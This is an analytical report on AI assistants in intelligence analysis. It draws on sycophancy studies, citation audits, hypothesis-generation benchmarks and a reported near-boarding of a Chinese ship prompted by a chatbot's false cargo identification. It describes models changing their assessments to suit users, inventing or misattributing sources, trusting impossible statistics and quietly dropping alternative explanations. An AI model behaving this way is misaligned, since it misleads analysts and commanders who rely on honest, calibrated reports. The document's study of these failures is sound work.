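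The wording of a question can affect an assistant's assessment even when the user hasn't said which answer they want. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test in which 14 models judged the same content under a positively and a negatively phrased question. For some models, the two verdicts were inconsistent up to 66 percent of the time. An analyst who asks whether State A will invade could therefore get a different assessment from one who asks whether it will refrain from invading.

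### When a changed answer is sound

An assistant that never changed its assessment would also be a bad analyst. *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, points out that changing an answer can be rational, because a user's message may contain valid evidence. Suppose the minister reports that new satellite images show no field hospitals near the border. If their absence is twice as likely during an exercise as before an invasion, the odds of invasion fall from 70:30 to 35:30, and the assistant should lower its estimate from 70 percent to about 54 percent.

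"I don't think that's right" is almost no evidence by itself. It may be stronger evidence from a minister who has just spoken to State A's president, but the assistant would need to ask what the minister had learned. A fair test is to have the assistant give the same new evidence to a reader who wants a war and to one who does not. It should lower the probability to 54 percent for both.

Yao and colleagues suggest that a sound model would keep a firmly held answer when someone objects without giving a reason, give more weight to credible sources than to discredited ones, and yield less when it had been surer at first. None of the 13 model versions they tested did all three, though at least one version did each. When a user named a wrong answer after the model had given the right one, tuned versions changed their answers on 61 to 100 percent of questions. The same sentence placed before the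 question changed only 12 to 52 percent of their answers.

Counting switched answers can also miss part of a reader's influence. Suppose a reader's objection cuts an assistant's estimated odds of invasion by a factor of about 2.7. An assistant that started at 70 percent drops to 46 percent and changes its answer from yes to no. One that started at 95 percent drops to 87 percent and still answers yes. The objection had the same effect on the odds in both cases, but a test that recorded only yes or no would miss the second change. Since tuned models tend to be more confident in their answers, they can look independent in such a test without being any less open to influence.

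### Adapting to a reader without changing the assessment

ICD 203 also requires analysis to be relevant to the customer, so a fair test cannot penalize every difference between drafts for different readers. A general planning reinforcements needs to know when and where an attack might come, while a diplomat needs to know what concessions State A wants. The papers written for them can differ in most of their content, but both should give the same probability of invasion and mention the shared source.

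A reader may also ask for a one-sided or hypothetical paper for good reasons. A minister planning for fuel shortages can ask what would happen if State A invaded, and the assistant can accept this as long as it labels the premise as an assumption in the draft. An analyst can ask for the strongest case that State A will invade to test the main judgment. Either paper becomes misleading if someone later presents it as the assessment.

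### Which models resist

How well an assistant resists one kind of pressure doesn't reliably predict how well it resists another. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the tuned Mistral model kept nearly all of its firmest answers when a user only expressed doubt, but gave up nearly all of them when the user named an alternative. The tuned Qwen2.5 model gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers when the user named an alternative. These are small, older models that answered without reasoning first.

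Reasoning may help, but it makes a draft harder to review. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) argues that reasoning reduces sycophancy but can also mask it. If so, an analyst who reads a careful justification for a lower figure cannot assume that the evidence led to that figure. In the hospital experiment, the four leading models could reason and run their own calculations, but their answers still shifted. Those models date from 2025, and these studies do not measure how well their newer successors resist the same requests.

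None of these studies varied the wishes of a policymaker or a military commander. An agency could easily do so with the three border reports by telling the assistant in some runs that the commander wants to attack first and in others that the commander hopes to withdraw troops. If the probabilities in repeated drafts had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 63 drafts for each commander would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The agency would also need to record whether each draft mentioned the shared source and the possible exercise, because an assistant could leave the figure at 70 percent and drop the reasons for doubting it.

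## Tests of sourcing and alternative hypotheses

A draft can give a well-calibrated probability of invasion and still violate ICD 203 by not mentioning that reports share a source or that the activity might be an exercise. Researchers have tested how assistants handle sources and alternative explanations, but mostly with news, science and web pages rather than intelligence reports.

### Invented and unsupported citations

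An assistant can make three kinds of sourcing error. It can cite a document that does not exist, or a real document that does not support the claim. It can also cite the right document without saying how old it is, whether its author has a motive to mislead, or whether it is independent of the other sources. A program can find most invented citations by trying the links, and a patient reader can find unsupported claims by opening the documents. Missing details about a source are harder to notice because the reader must already know something about it.

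In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked about 23,000 links that ten commercial systems gave in answers to 100 research questions. They counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine web archive had never saved a copy. By this measure, the systems invented between 3 and 13 percent of their links. These figures are estimates because the archive misses some real pages.

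Deep research agents, which search in several steps and write long reports, invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for assistants with ordinary web search. But the first figure comes from only two agents. Google's gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3 percent of them, while OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary assistants.

These systems are now old, and invented links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool to check their own links, the share that failed to open fell below 1 percent for each model.

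A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,863 citations from agents working on unsolved biomedical questions. The agents had invented only 0.7 percent of them, but 15.9 percent of the real ones did not support the claim. Someone who checked only that the cited papers existed would have missed these unsupported claims.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers about the news that four free assistants gave in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and a significant problem with sourcing in 31 percent.

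| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

The sourcing grade combines unsupported claims, answers without sources, and false statements about sources, so it does not give a separate rate for each. Some assistants invented links to the broadcasters' websites. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but do not support it. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian channel's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that the channel had denied it. An intelligence analyst would make the same mistake by treating a lack of reporting as a denial.

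Each question also included a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. This may have produced faults that ordinary users would see less often, such as false claims that a broadcaster had not covered a story. The assistants were improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 percent in the first study to 37 percent in this one.

No 2026 successor seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a newer series by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The charity found that the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. However, its transparency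 grade combines the use of good sources with other matters, including whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty.

### Source quality, motive and independence

In intelligence work, a missing description of a source matters more than a faulty citation. Curveball existed, and his reports said what the 2002 estimate claimed, so citations to him would have passed a check for invented or unsupported sources.

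The EBU and BBC evaluators noticed this kind of omission but did not score it. Yle's team wrote that assistants treated "all sources as equally reliable", placing personal blogs beside established news organizations without comment. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a website that the Czech army's secret service had linked to Russian disinformation. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin sources and a Russian embassy, and left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office.

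Other researchers grade the sources themselves. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, rated 3,996 sources cited by assistants and search tools on eight qualities, including freshness, authority and objectivity. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a similar method for policy and security questions, which sorts sources into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and flags outlets under state control. These ratings could show whether an assistant picks good sources. But an analyst may have good reason to cite a state-controlled outlet, for instance to report a government's position, as long as the draft labels it as state-controlled.

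Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested source independence more directly in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They examined 256 answers that had passed an automatic check for correctness, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. In 33.2 percent of the answers, the assistant cited several web pages that traced back to the same original source.

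A reader who treats repeated reports as independent evidence can become far too confident. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of invasion at 20 percent before seeing any reports, and each report is four times as likely to appear if an invasion is coming as if one is not. One report raises the estimate to 50 percent, and a second, independent report raises it to 80 percent. If the second report only repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

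Zhao and colleagues grade answers from 1 to 7 by the first step at which they fail. The steps check whether a citation exists, whether several sources support the main claim, whether those sources are independent, and how the answer handles conflicts between them. But if all the evidence comes from one original source, a truthful answer can score no higher than 3. An assistant that said "these three reports have one source" would get the same grade as one that did not mention it. The audit therefore measures whether the evidence is independent but gives no credit for the warning that analysts should give under ICD 203. None of the other audits described here measures that warning either.

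An assistant has to judge a source's quality before it can describe that quality. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one scenario, a source said it had studied 2,400 customers and gave a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The interval should be about 3.5 points wide for that many customers and a retention rate of about 75 percent.

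The models identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time when the researchers asked them to review this claim by itself. In the group discussion, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the claim in only 12 to 29 percent of cases, and often relied on the source anyway. Across all the scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of a method increased a source's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid statistics did. Precise detail evidently makes a source more persuasive to these models even when the detail cannot be true, and an adversary could exploit this.

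Telling the models to check the statistics made several of them distrust the valid figures too. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no model learned to tell valid statistics from impossible ones, but their results for Opus 4.5 are slightly better than that. On a scale where 1 means a model fully adopts the source's figure, the instruction reduced the influence of the impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 by 0.24 and that of the valid ones by 0.05.

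### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method for weighing alternatives is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. It is meant to stop analysts from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting evidence for it. The analyst works through eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, including unwelcome ones.
2. List the evidence and assumptions, including anything one would expect to see but hasn't.
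3. Make a table and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove items that do not help to choose between the hypotheses, and reconsider the list.
5. Rank the hypotheses by the evidence against them rather than the evidence for them.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that could be mistaken or deceptive.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, not only the leading one.
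8. Name future events that would change the ranking.

Here is a small version for the border example, including the missing field hospitals mentioned earlier. Heuer's method requires only the words; the percentages are invented and give the chance of seeing each item if the hypothesis is true.

| Evidence | Invasion within 30 days | Coercive exercise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops massing near the frontier | Consistent (95%) | Consistent (95%) | 1 |
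| Bridging equipment beside the river | Consistent (80%) | Consistent (80%) | 1 |
| No field hospitals | Inconsistent (30%) | Consistent (60%) | 0.5 |

The analyst updates the odds of invasion against an exercise by multiplying them by the ratio in the last column. An analyst who started at 50–50 would still be at 50–50 after learning about the troops and the bridging equipment, because State A would need both for a convincing bluff. Twenty more reports of the same kind would not change the odds. The missing field hospitals would reduce the chance of invasion to one in three.

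The troops do count against another hypothesis, that nothing unusual is happening. An item's diagnostic value therefore depends on which hypotheses are on the list.

The table also shows a weakness in the longer border draft. Its three reports are no reason to think an invasion more likely than an exercise, unless they contain details that an exercise would lack. The draft needs to state another basis for its figure of 70 percent, such as State A's past behaviour.

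The method leaves much to the analyst's judgment. A rating of "inconsistent" does not distinguish evidence that is half as likely under a hypothesis from evidence that is nearly impossible under it. Two reports from one source can fill two rows and count twice. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) points out that the method also has no formal rule for how hypotheses interact or when the evidence is strong enough to commit to one.

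### Tests of the method with human analysts

Intelligence agencies taught the analysis of competing hypotheses for years with little evidence that it worked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task in which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence was mixed on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and there was some sign that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

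Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, also compared newly trained analysts with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, which is what the table is supposed to teach, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and more coherent. Statistical corrections helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61 percent.

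These were small experiments with artificial problems, and a method that fails there might still help a team work through months of contradictory reporting. The method also leaves a record that a reviewer can check. Still, an agency can't assume that an assistant's assessment is better because it includes a table of hypotheses. ICD 203 requires analysts to weigh alternatives but doesn't require them to use this method.

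### Model aids for reading many reports

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which models had to find the hidden plot in three sets of fictional reports, of the kind that instructors use to train intelligence analysts. Each set contained between 41 and 111 reports, many of them irrelevant. Models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly when given the reports directly, mostly summarizing them instead of finding the plot.

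The researchers then added an "evidence tree". The system condensed each report to a short statement, searched for related statements, and joined them into a hypothesis that could grow as new reports arrived. The tree helped most with the largest set of reports and only slightly with the others. The system also sorted relevant from irrelevant reports somewhat better than a standard clustering program. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81, 0.78 and 0.65, compared with 0.65, 0.72 and 0.56 for the clustering program.

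Even with this help, the models missed what the reports only implied. In one set, several clues suggested that a ship bound for Boston carried dangerous cargo, but the models only repeated facts about the ship and its crew. In a smaller test, a model guessed that two people with similar names might be connected, but not after the researchers added two more people.

These failures are probably weak evidence about current assistants. Yousuf and colleagues report substantial improvement in early trials with OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. Their scoring was also unreliable. On one common measure of text similarity, a model's answer for one plot scored 0.81 against that plot's solution and 0.80 against the solution to a different plot.

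### HypoArena

In July 2026, *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HypoArena, a much larger test with 988 cases from six fields. The researchers started with finished documents, such as accident reports and scientific papers, and had a model remove the conclusions while keeping the facts. A second process checked that the remaining text did not reveal the answer. Experts reviewed 60 of the cases and passed 92 percent of them on every criterion.

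Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses and supporting evidence for each case. In single-pass mode, a model answered directly, while in agent mode it could choose from 12 structured techniques and apply several in sequence. The techniques, which came from an intelligence analysis textbook that Heuer co-wrote, included analysis of competing hypotheses, structured brainstorming and chronologies.

Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the answers in pairs on how well the hypotheses fitted the facts, whether they went beyond the obvious, and how good the evidence was. For cases that called for several hypotheses, the criteria also included their range, distinctness and usefulness to an investigator. Each pair was compared twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the results were converted into ratings using a formula related to Bradley–Terry. In single-pass mode, the ratings ranged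 from about 1,290 to 1,654. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the three highest ratings, ahead of the hypotheses drawn from the original documents.

The judge's ranking of the models matched the experts' ranking well overall, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) of 0.90 across 1,500 comparisons. The correlation was 0.97 in finance, 0.85 in social science and only 0.53 in biomedicine. The experts did not judge safety investigations, the closest of the six fields to intelligence work. A second model acting as judge produced much the same ranking, though it agreed with the first on only about two-thirds of individual comparisons.

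On average across all models and fields, the techniques made almost no difference. Nine models improved and six got worse. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58. Separating the published ratings by field shows a clearer pattern.

| Field | Cases | Hypotheses per answer | Models that improved / got worse | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | 103 | Several | 12 / 3 | +38 |
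| Financial analysis | 114 | Several | 11 / 4 | +24 |
| IT operations | 146 | Several | 10 / 5 | +13 |
| Machine learning | 218 | One | 5 / 10 | −17 |
| Social science | 163 | One | 4 / 11 | −25 |
| Biomedical science | 244 | One | 2 / 13 | −34 |

The techniques tended to help where a model could submit several hypotheses and to hurt where it had to submit one, as might be expected of methods designed to widen a search. This is encouraging for the border question, which has several possible answers. But the fields differ in subject as well as format, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered. Much of the gain also comes from Kimi K2.5, without which the average improvement in finance falls from 24 points to 11.

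Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' intermediate work and found what they call candidate compression. A model would explore several plausible explanations, then leave most of them out of its final answer. An analyst who saw only that answer would not know the model had considered the others.

### Whether the alternatives change the judgment

HypoArena scores models on the quality of their list of hypotheses, but does not require them to say how probable each one is or which they would choose. A model could score well by naming the coercive exercise and still put the chance of invasion at 95 percent.

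Evidence from other tests is mixed. ChatGPT was better calibrated on science questions when Tian and colleagues asked it for several guesses, so considering alternatives can affect a model's stated confidence. The workplace discussions show that a model can also express a doubt that has little effect on its conclusion. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called an impossibly narrow interval "suspicious" but still decided to give the source significant weight. A paragraph on alternatives at the end of an intelligence draft could have just as little effect on the draft's conclusions.

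An agency could test for this by asking an assistant for the probability of each hypothesis before and after it writes the paragraph. If the hypotheses cover every possibility without overlapping, the probabilities should add up to 100 percent. The agency could then add evidence that favours one hypothesis, such as the missing field hospitals, and evidence that favours neither, such as another report of massing troops. Only the field hospitals should change the relative probabilities of invasion and exercise. If the assistant's main figure never changes, it has listed the alternatives without weighing them. An assistant that also changes the figure in response to the troop report has misunderstood the evidence.

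### Preference tuning, ability and retrieval

None of these studies shows that preference tuning causes poor sourcing or neglect of alternatives, and most tested only finished assistants.

The evidence that retrieval is at fault is better for invented links. Every link that failed to open from four of OpenAI's search assistants appeared to be invented, whereas many of the dead links from other systems, including OpenAI's research agent, led to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues think the four assistants may have been writing links without taking them from search results, though the researchers could not inspect the systems. The missed ship cargo looks more like a limit of ability, since a model that reasoned for longer did better.

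Pradhan and Goley come closest to blaming human preferences. They suggest that models trained on human choices may learn to reward the appearance of rigour, because people are also impressed by irrelevant equations and jargon. They also suggest that because published statistics are almost always consistent, models learn little from their training text about how to spot impossible ones. They report that the later training they examined strengthened models' tendency to trust analytical language but did not teach them to check the numbers. That training included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which does not require human preferences.

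An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that rewarding a model for handling sources well can improve how it uses them. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, fixed questions and documents, and used this reward to train it only to write the answer. Its average grade from an independent model rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on the seven-point scale. The documents were the same before and after training, so poor retrieval cannot explain the lower grade. The model could learn to use its sources better, but its earlier training had not taught it to. The experiment did not test whether human raters would have rewarded the better answers.

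To test whether preference tuning leads a model to omit caveats, researchers could give the three border reports to copies of one model from immediately before and after tuning, and count how often each copy's drafts mention the shared source and the possible exercise. They could also show raters pairs of drafts that differ only in whether they mention these two points. If raters preferred the drafts without them, and the tuned model left them out more often, that would be good evidence that preference tuning was responsible.

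## Reports from intelligence and military use

In most of the tests described so far, researchers knew the right answer and could read what each assistant wrote. Intelligence agencies use assistants on classified material, so outsiders usually learn how one affected an assessment only if somebody tells a reporter. That happened in September 2026 with a false American intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

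### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, told the story for CNN, based on four unnamed sources. The events took place in the spring, during the war with Iran. CNN's account and other outlets' summaries of it give roughly this sequence:

1. An analyst at United States Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo.
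2. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
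5. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

Schuler (2026) summarizes most of these details in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's sources described the boarding party and the other two described the aircraft. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

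Many outlets repeated the story within days, but all relied on CNN, so together they count as one source, like the two overlapping reports in the border example. CNN's four sources may not be independent either, since they could all have read the same internal review. Most of the retellings credit officials with finding the error, but The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst, probably because it misread a sentence in CNN's story.

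### The steps compared with ICD 203

ICD 203 may not have bound the analyst directly, because Special Operations Command is not one of the 18 agencies and offices that ODNI coordinates. The directive also covers analysis rather than raw reports that only pass on what a source said, and it is unclear which kind of report this was. Its standards still help identify the likely faults.

| Step | Apparent fault | Standard |
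|---|---|---|
| Asking about the manifest | The analyst did not catch the error by checking the answer against the underlying records | Accuracy |
| Combining open and secret sources | Readers may not have known which source supported the identification | Description of sources |
| Identifying the cargo | A chatbot's inference became a statement about what was on board | Separating information from judgments |
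| Settling on nuclear components | No sign that anyone weighed an innocent explanation | Analysis of alternatives |
| Writing the report | No sign of a probability or a level of confidence | Likelihood and analytic confidence |

Nobody has published the report, so each row is an inference. The evidence is strongest for the sourcing faults. Officials seem to have learned only on closer inspection that a chatbot had identified the cargo, which suggests that the report did not mention this prominently or at all.

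The evidence on likelihood is weaker, because a report that described the cargo as "likely" to be nuclear components could have prompted the same preparations. A commander might reasonably launch aircraft on a 20 percent chance, since the aircraft can turn back. Boarding a Chinese ship would require much stronger evidence, so a commander deciding whether to board would need to know if the probability was 20 percent or 95 percent.

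That probability depends partly on how rare such cargoes are. Suppose one in 1,000 of the ships that analysts ask about carries nuclear components, and a chatbot flags 99 percent of those ships and 1 percent of the others. In 100,000 queries it would flag 99 ships correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be right. If analysts asked only about ships they already suspected, and one in 20 of those carried such components, about 84 percent of the alarms would be right. These figures are invented, but an analyst would need to make a similar estimate before turning the chatbot's answer into a probability. The reader would also need to know why the ship was under suspicion.

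### The effect of an official format

The analyst's second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. It put the finding into the kind of document that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). To Schuler, too, the familiar format seems to have made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

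Readers had good reason to trust the standard report format when people wrote every report by hand, because someone had at least assembled the sources and composed the text. An assistant can now produce the same format in seconds from a claim that nobody has checked, so readers can infer much less about the work behind a report from its headings and phrasing.

This could happen even with an assistant that had no tendency to please. Formatting a finding is an ordinary request, and doing it perfectly would still have made the false claim look more official.

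The second step might also have changed the wording. If the chatbot first wrote that the cargo "may include" parts with nuclear uses, and the finished report stated that the ship was carrying them, the formatting removed the doubt, much as dropping "we judge" did in the 2002 public paper on Iraq. None of CNN's sources is known to have described such a change. Comparing the chatbot's first answer with the finished report would show whether it happened.

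How much the format influenced the commanders is also unknown. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in an assistant's answers, but they did not test official layouts. Researchers could do so by giving officers the same false claim as a chat reply, a plain memo or a standard intelligence report, then asking each officer how probable the claim was and what they would do next. If officers rated the claim more probable in the standard report, researchers could repeat the test with a line disclosing the chatbot's role and see whether the difference disappeared.

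### What could have caused the error

The public accounts do not identify the model, describe its training, or quote the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as Ornedo (2026) recounts in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. If that is right, the chatbot had probably gone through preference tuning either way, because developers of commercial assistants generally use it.

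That would not show that preference tuning caused the mistake. At least five explanations fit the published facts:

- The search brought up the wrong record, perhaps one about another ship.
- The chatbot found the right record, but the record was wrong.
- The chatbot misread a technical term or a cargo code.
- The chatbot found a weak match and presented it as a firm identification.
- The analyst's question suggested nuclear components, and the chatbot went along with the suggestion.

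Only the last two resemble the overconfidence and sycophancy that researchers have linked to preference tuning, and both can arise in other ways. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination and reports that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". People use "hallucination" for nearly all of these faults, so the term is too broad to identify which one occurred.

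Investigators with access to the system's logs could narrow the list of possible causes. They could first read the records that the chatbot retrieved to check whether any were wrong or misleading. They could then ask the same system the question many times, in the analyst's words and in neutral ones. If it named nuclear components only when the question hinted at them, the analyst's wording probably caused the error. If it named them every time, the investigators would look at the data or at the model's ability to read it. To test whether preference tuning was responsible, they would also need a copy of the model from just before that stage of training, which a vendor might not have kept or might not want to share.

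### Official responses

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. The command responsible for American forces in the Middle East did not immediately answer AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling Ornedo that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports "as a matter of policy".

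Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons then asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to "potential AI-hallucination" and relies on public reports, so it is not a second confirmation. Warner and Reed may know more than they can write, however, because they are the senior Democrats on the intelligence and armed services committees. No inspector general seems to have announced a review or published a finding since.

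The senators wrote that strong tradecraft standards should ensure that no intelligence product contains AI-generated errors. No agency could guarantee that, any more than it could guarantee reports free of human error. A more achievable rule would require that a second person be able to trace each important claim to a record and check it before the report goes out. In the ship's case, officials apparently did this when aircraft were already in the air.

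Their letter also cites a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the strike killed about 120 children at a school, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to press reports, the causes were old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the platform, says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

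If the press reports are right, the fault at Minab came from data that had once been correct, rather than from invention as in the ship report. ICD 203 calls for analysts to state the age of their information because correct information can become outdated. An assistant could mislead a commander by copying an old record accurately but leaving out its date.

### How far agencies use assistants

American officials have been much more open about their plans for AI than about its results. Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026. The memo announcing it, which The Jerusalem Post quotes from CNN's story, describes a plan to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel", at every level of classification.

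On 1 May the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified systems. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. The agreements cover networks for information up to the secret level and networks for more tightly restricted material. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had given "virtually no details" about the contracts.

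The intelligence agencies had started earlier, with material that was easier to check. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarizes unclassified and publicly or commercially available material and answers questions about it. An analyst can usually check an Osiris summary by opening a public document. When a chatbot draws on intercepts, as in the ship's case, some readers of the resulting report may lack clearance to see the originals, so they depend more on the analyst to have checked them.

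These announcements show that many analysts can use an assistant, but not how many use one to draft assessments. An analyst might use one to translate a document, search a database, shorten a paragraph or write the key judgment, and each use carries different risks. No agency has published the share of its products that contain an assistant's text, the most useful figure for judging how far any bias in assistants could spread.

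Safeguards appear to vary widely. CNN's sources said that different organizations use different tools and that there is no single standard for verifying AI output. The Maritime Executive adds that, according to those sources, comparable errors had happened before, and the military has no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. The summaries don't include the sources' descriptions of those earlier errors, so it is hard to tell whether "comparable" means another false report that reached commanders or a mistake that a colleague caught early.

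The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides firmer evidence on oversight. It found that the Pentagon office chosen in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The vacancies make it less likely that the department could have written and enforced common rules by the spring, when the false report circulated, though they do not show that analysts check their work badly.

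Secrecy hides successes as well as failures. An assistant may have helped an analyst find a real shipment of weapons parts that same month, and the agency would have good reason not to disclose it. Reporters are also more likely to hear about an error that put aircraft in the air than about one that an editor deleted. Outsiders do not know how many AI-assisted reports exist, so they cannot tell whether one in 100 or one in 100,000 contains a dangerous error. They also lack the error rate for reports that people write alone, which the Iraq estimate shows is not zero.

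### What practitioners and officials think

Debora Pfaff warned in June 2026 that people may give too much weight to AI output because it sounds authoritative. The ship report fits this warning, and so do the experiments in which readers relied on plain answers almost as much as on emphatic ones. But the ship report could also be explained more simply by a busy analyst trusting a tool that had usually been right. Articles in the CIA's journal in September 2026 include more favourable views of AI in analysis.

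The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. An analyst with 10,000 intercepts and a day to read them will miss most of what they contain. An assistant that finds 50 worth reading is useful even if ten turn out to be irrelevant, because the analyst can discard those after reading them. The danger Pfaff describes arises when the assistant also interprets the other 40 and the analyst doesn't read them. The essays on both sides are informed opinion, written by people who know the work but cannot publish most of the examples that persuaded them.

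CNN's sources were more critical. One complained that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Speed is also the main attraction for the Pentagon, whose officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China in military AI. In the Chinese state-run press, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who thinks the risk comes when speed takes precedence over verification. Shen knew only what CNN had reported, so Shen's agreement with CNN's source isn't additional evidence.

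The best earlier evidence on how senior readers treat AI-derived intelligence comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study by the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. Its researchers interviewed UK officials in 2023 and 2024. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the government's most senior intelligence assessments, commissioned the study with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

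The officials said they wanted a high level of assurance about a system's performance and security before basing a decision on its output. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and they trusted its findings more when intelligence that did not depend on AI supported them. Their technical knowledge varied greatly, and participants repeatedly suggested that decision-makers would need a basic understanding of AI before making important decisions with it.

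The researchers also concluded that refusing to use AI carries a risk because analysts who cannot search all the available data may miss important patterns. Their recommendations included guidance for analysts on communicating the uncertainty in AI-derived findings, training for decision-makers, and a formal programme to accredit AI systems for use in intelligence analysis.

The ship report suggests how these sensible habits could fail. Identifying a ship's cargo is the kind of task the British officials were more willing to trust to AI. A reader looking for corroboration might have found it in the mix of open and secret sources, although the same chatbot had interpreted both. Readers can be careful with AI-derived findings only if they are told that AI produced them. Legislators and researchers have since proposed rules that would require this disclosure.

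In the interviews, officials described how they would treat AI-derived intelligence in general, a limitation that experiments do not have. Someone who asks for strong assurance in an interview may accept much less during a war, when a ship is moving out of reach. The American commanders also worked in a different system, and nobody has published an interview with them. The British interviews are therefore better evidence of what officials want to know than of how they act without that information.

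The United States Air Force has posted a question for researchers on how to verify that AI output complies with ICD 203. It is a good question to ask before giving analysts a drafting tool, but a program that checked only the text would have the same box-ticking problem as human raters. The false report could have passed such a check, because somebody had to open the manifest to catch the error.

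## Trials of training methods and working procedures

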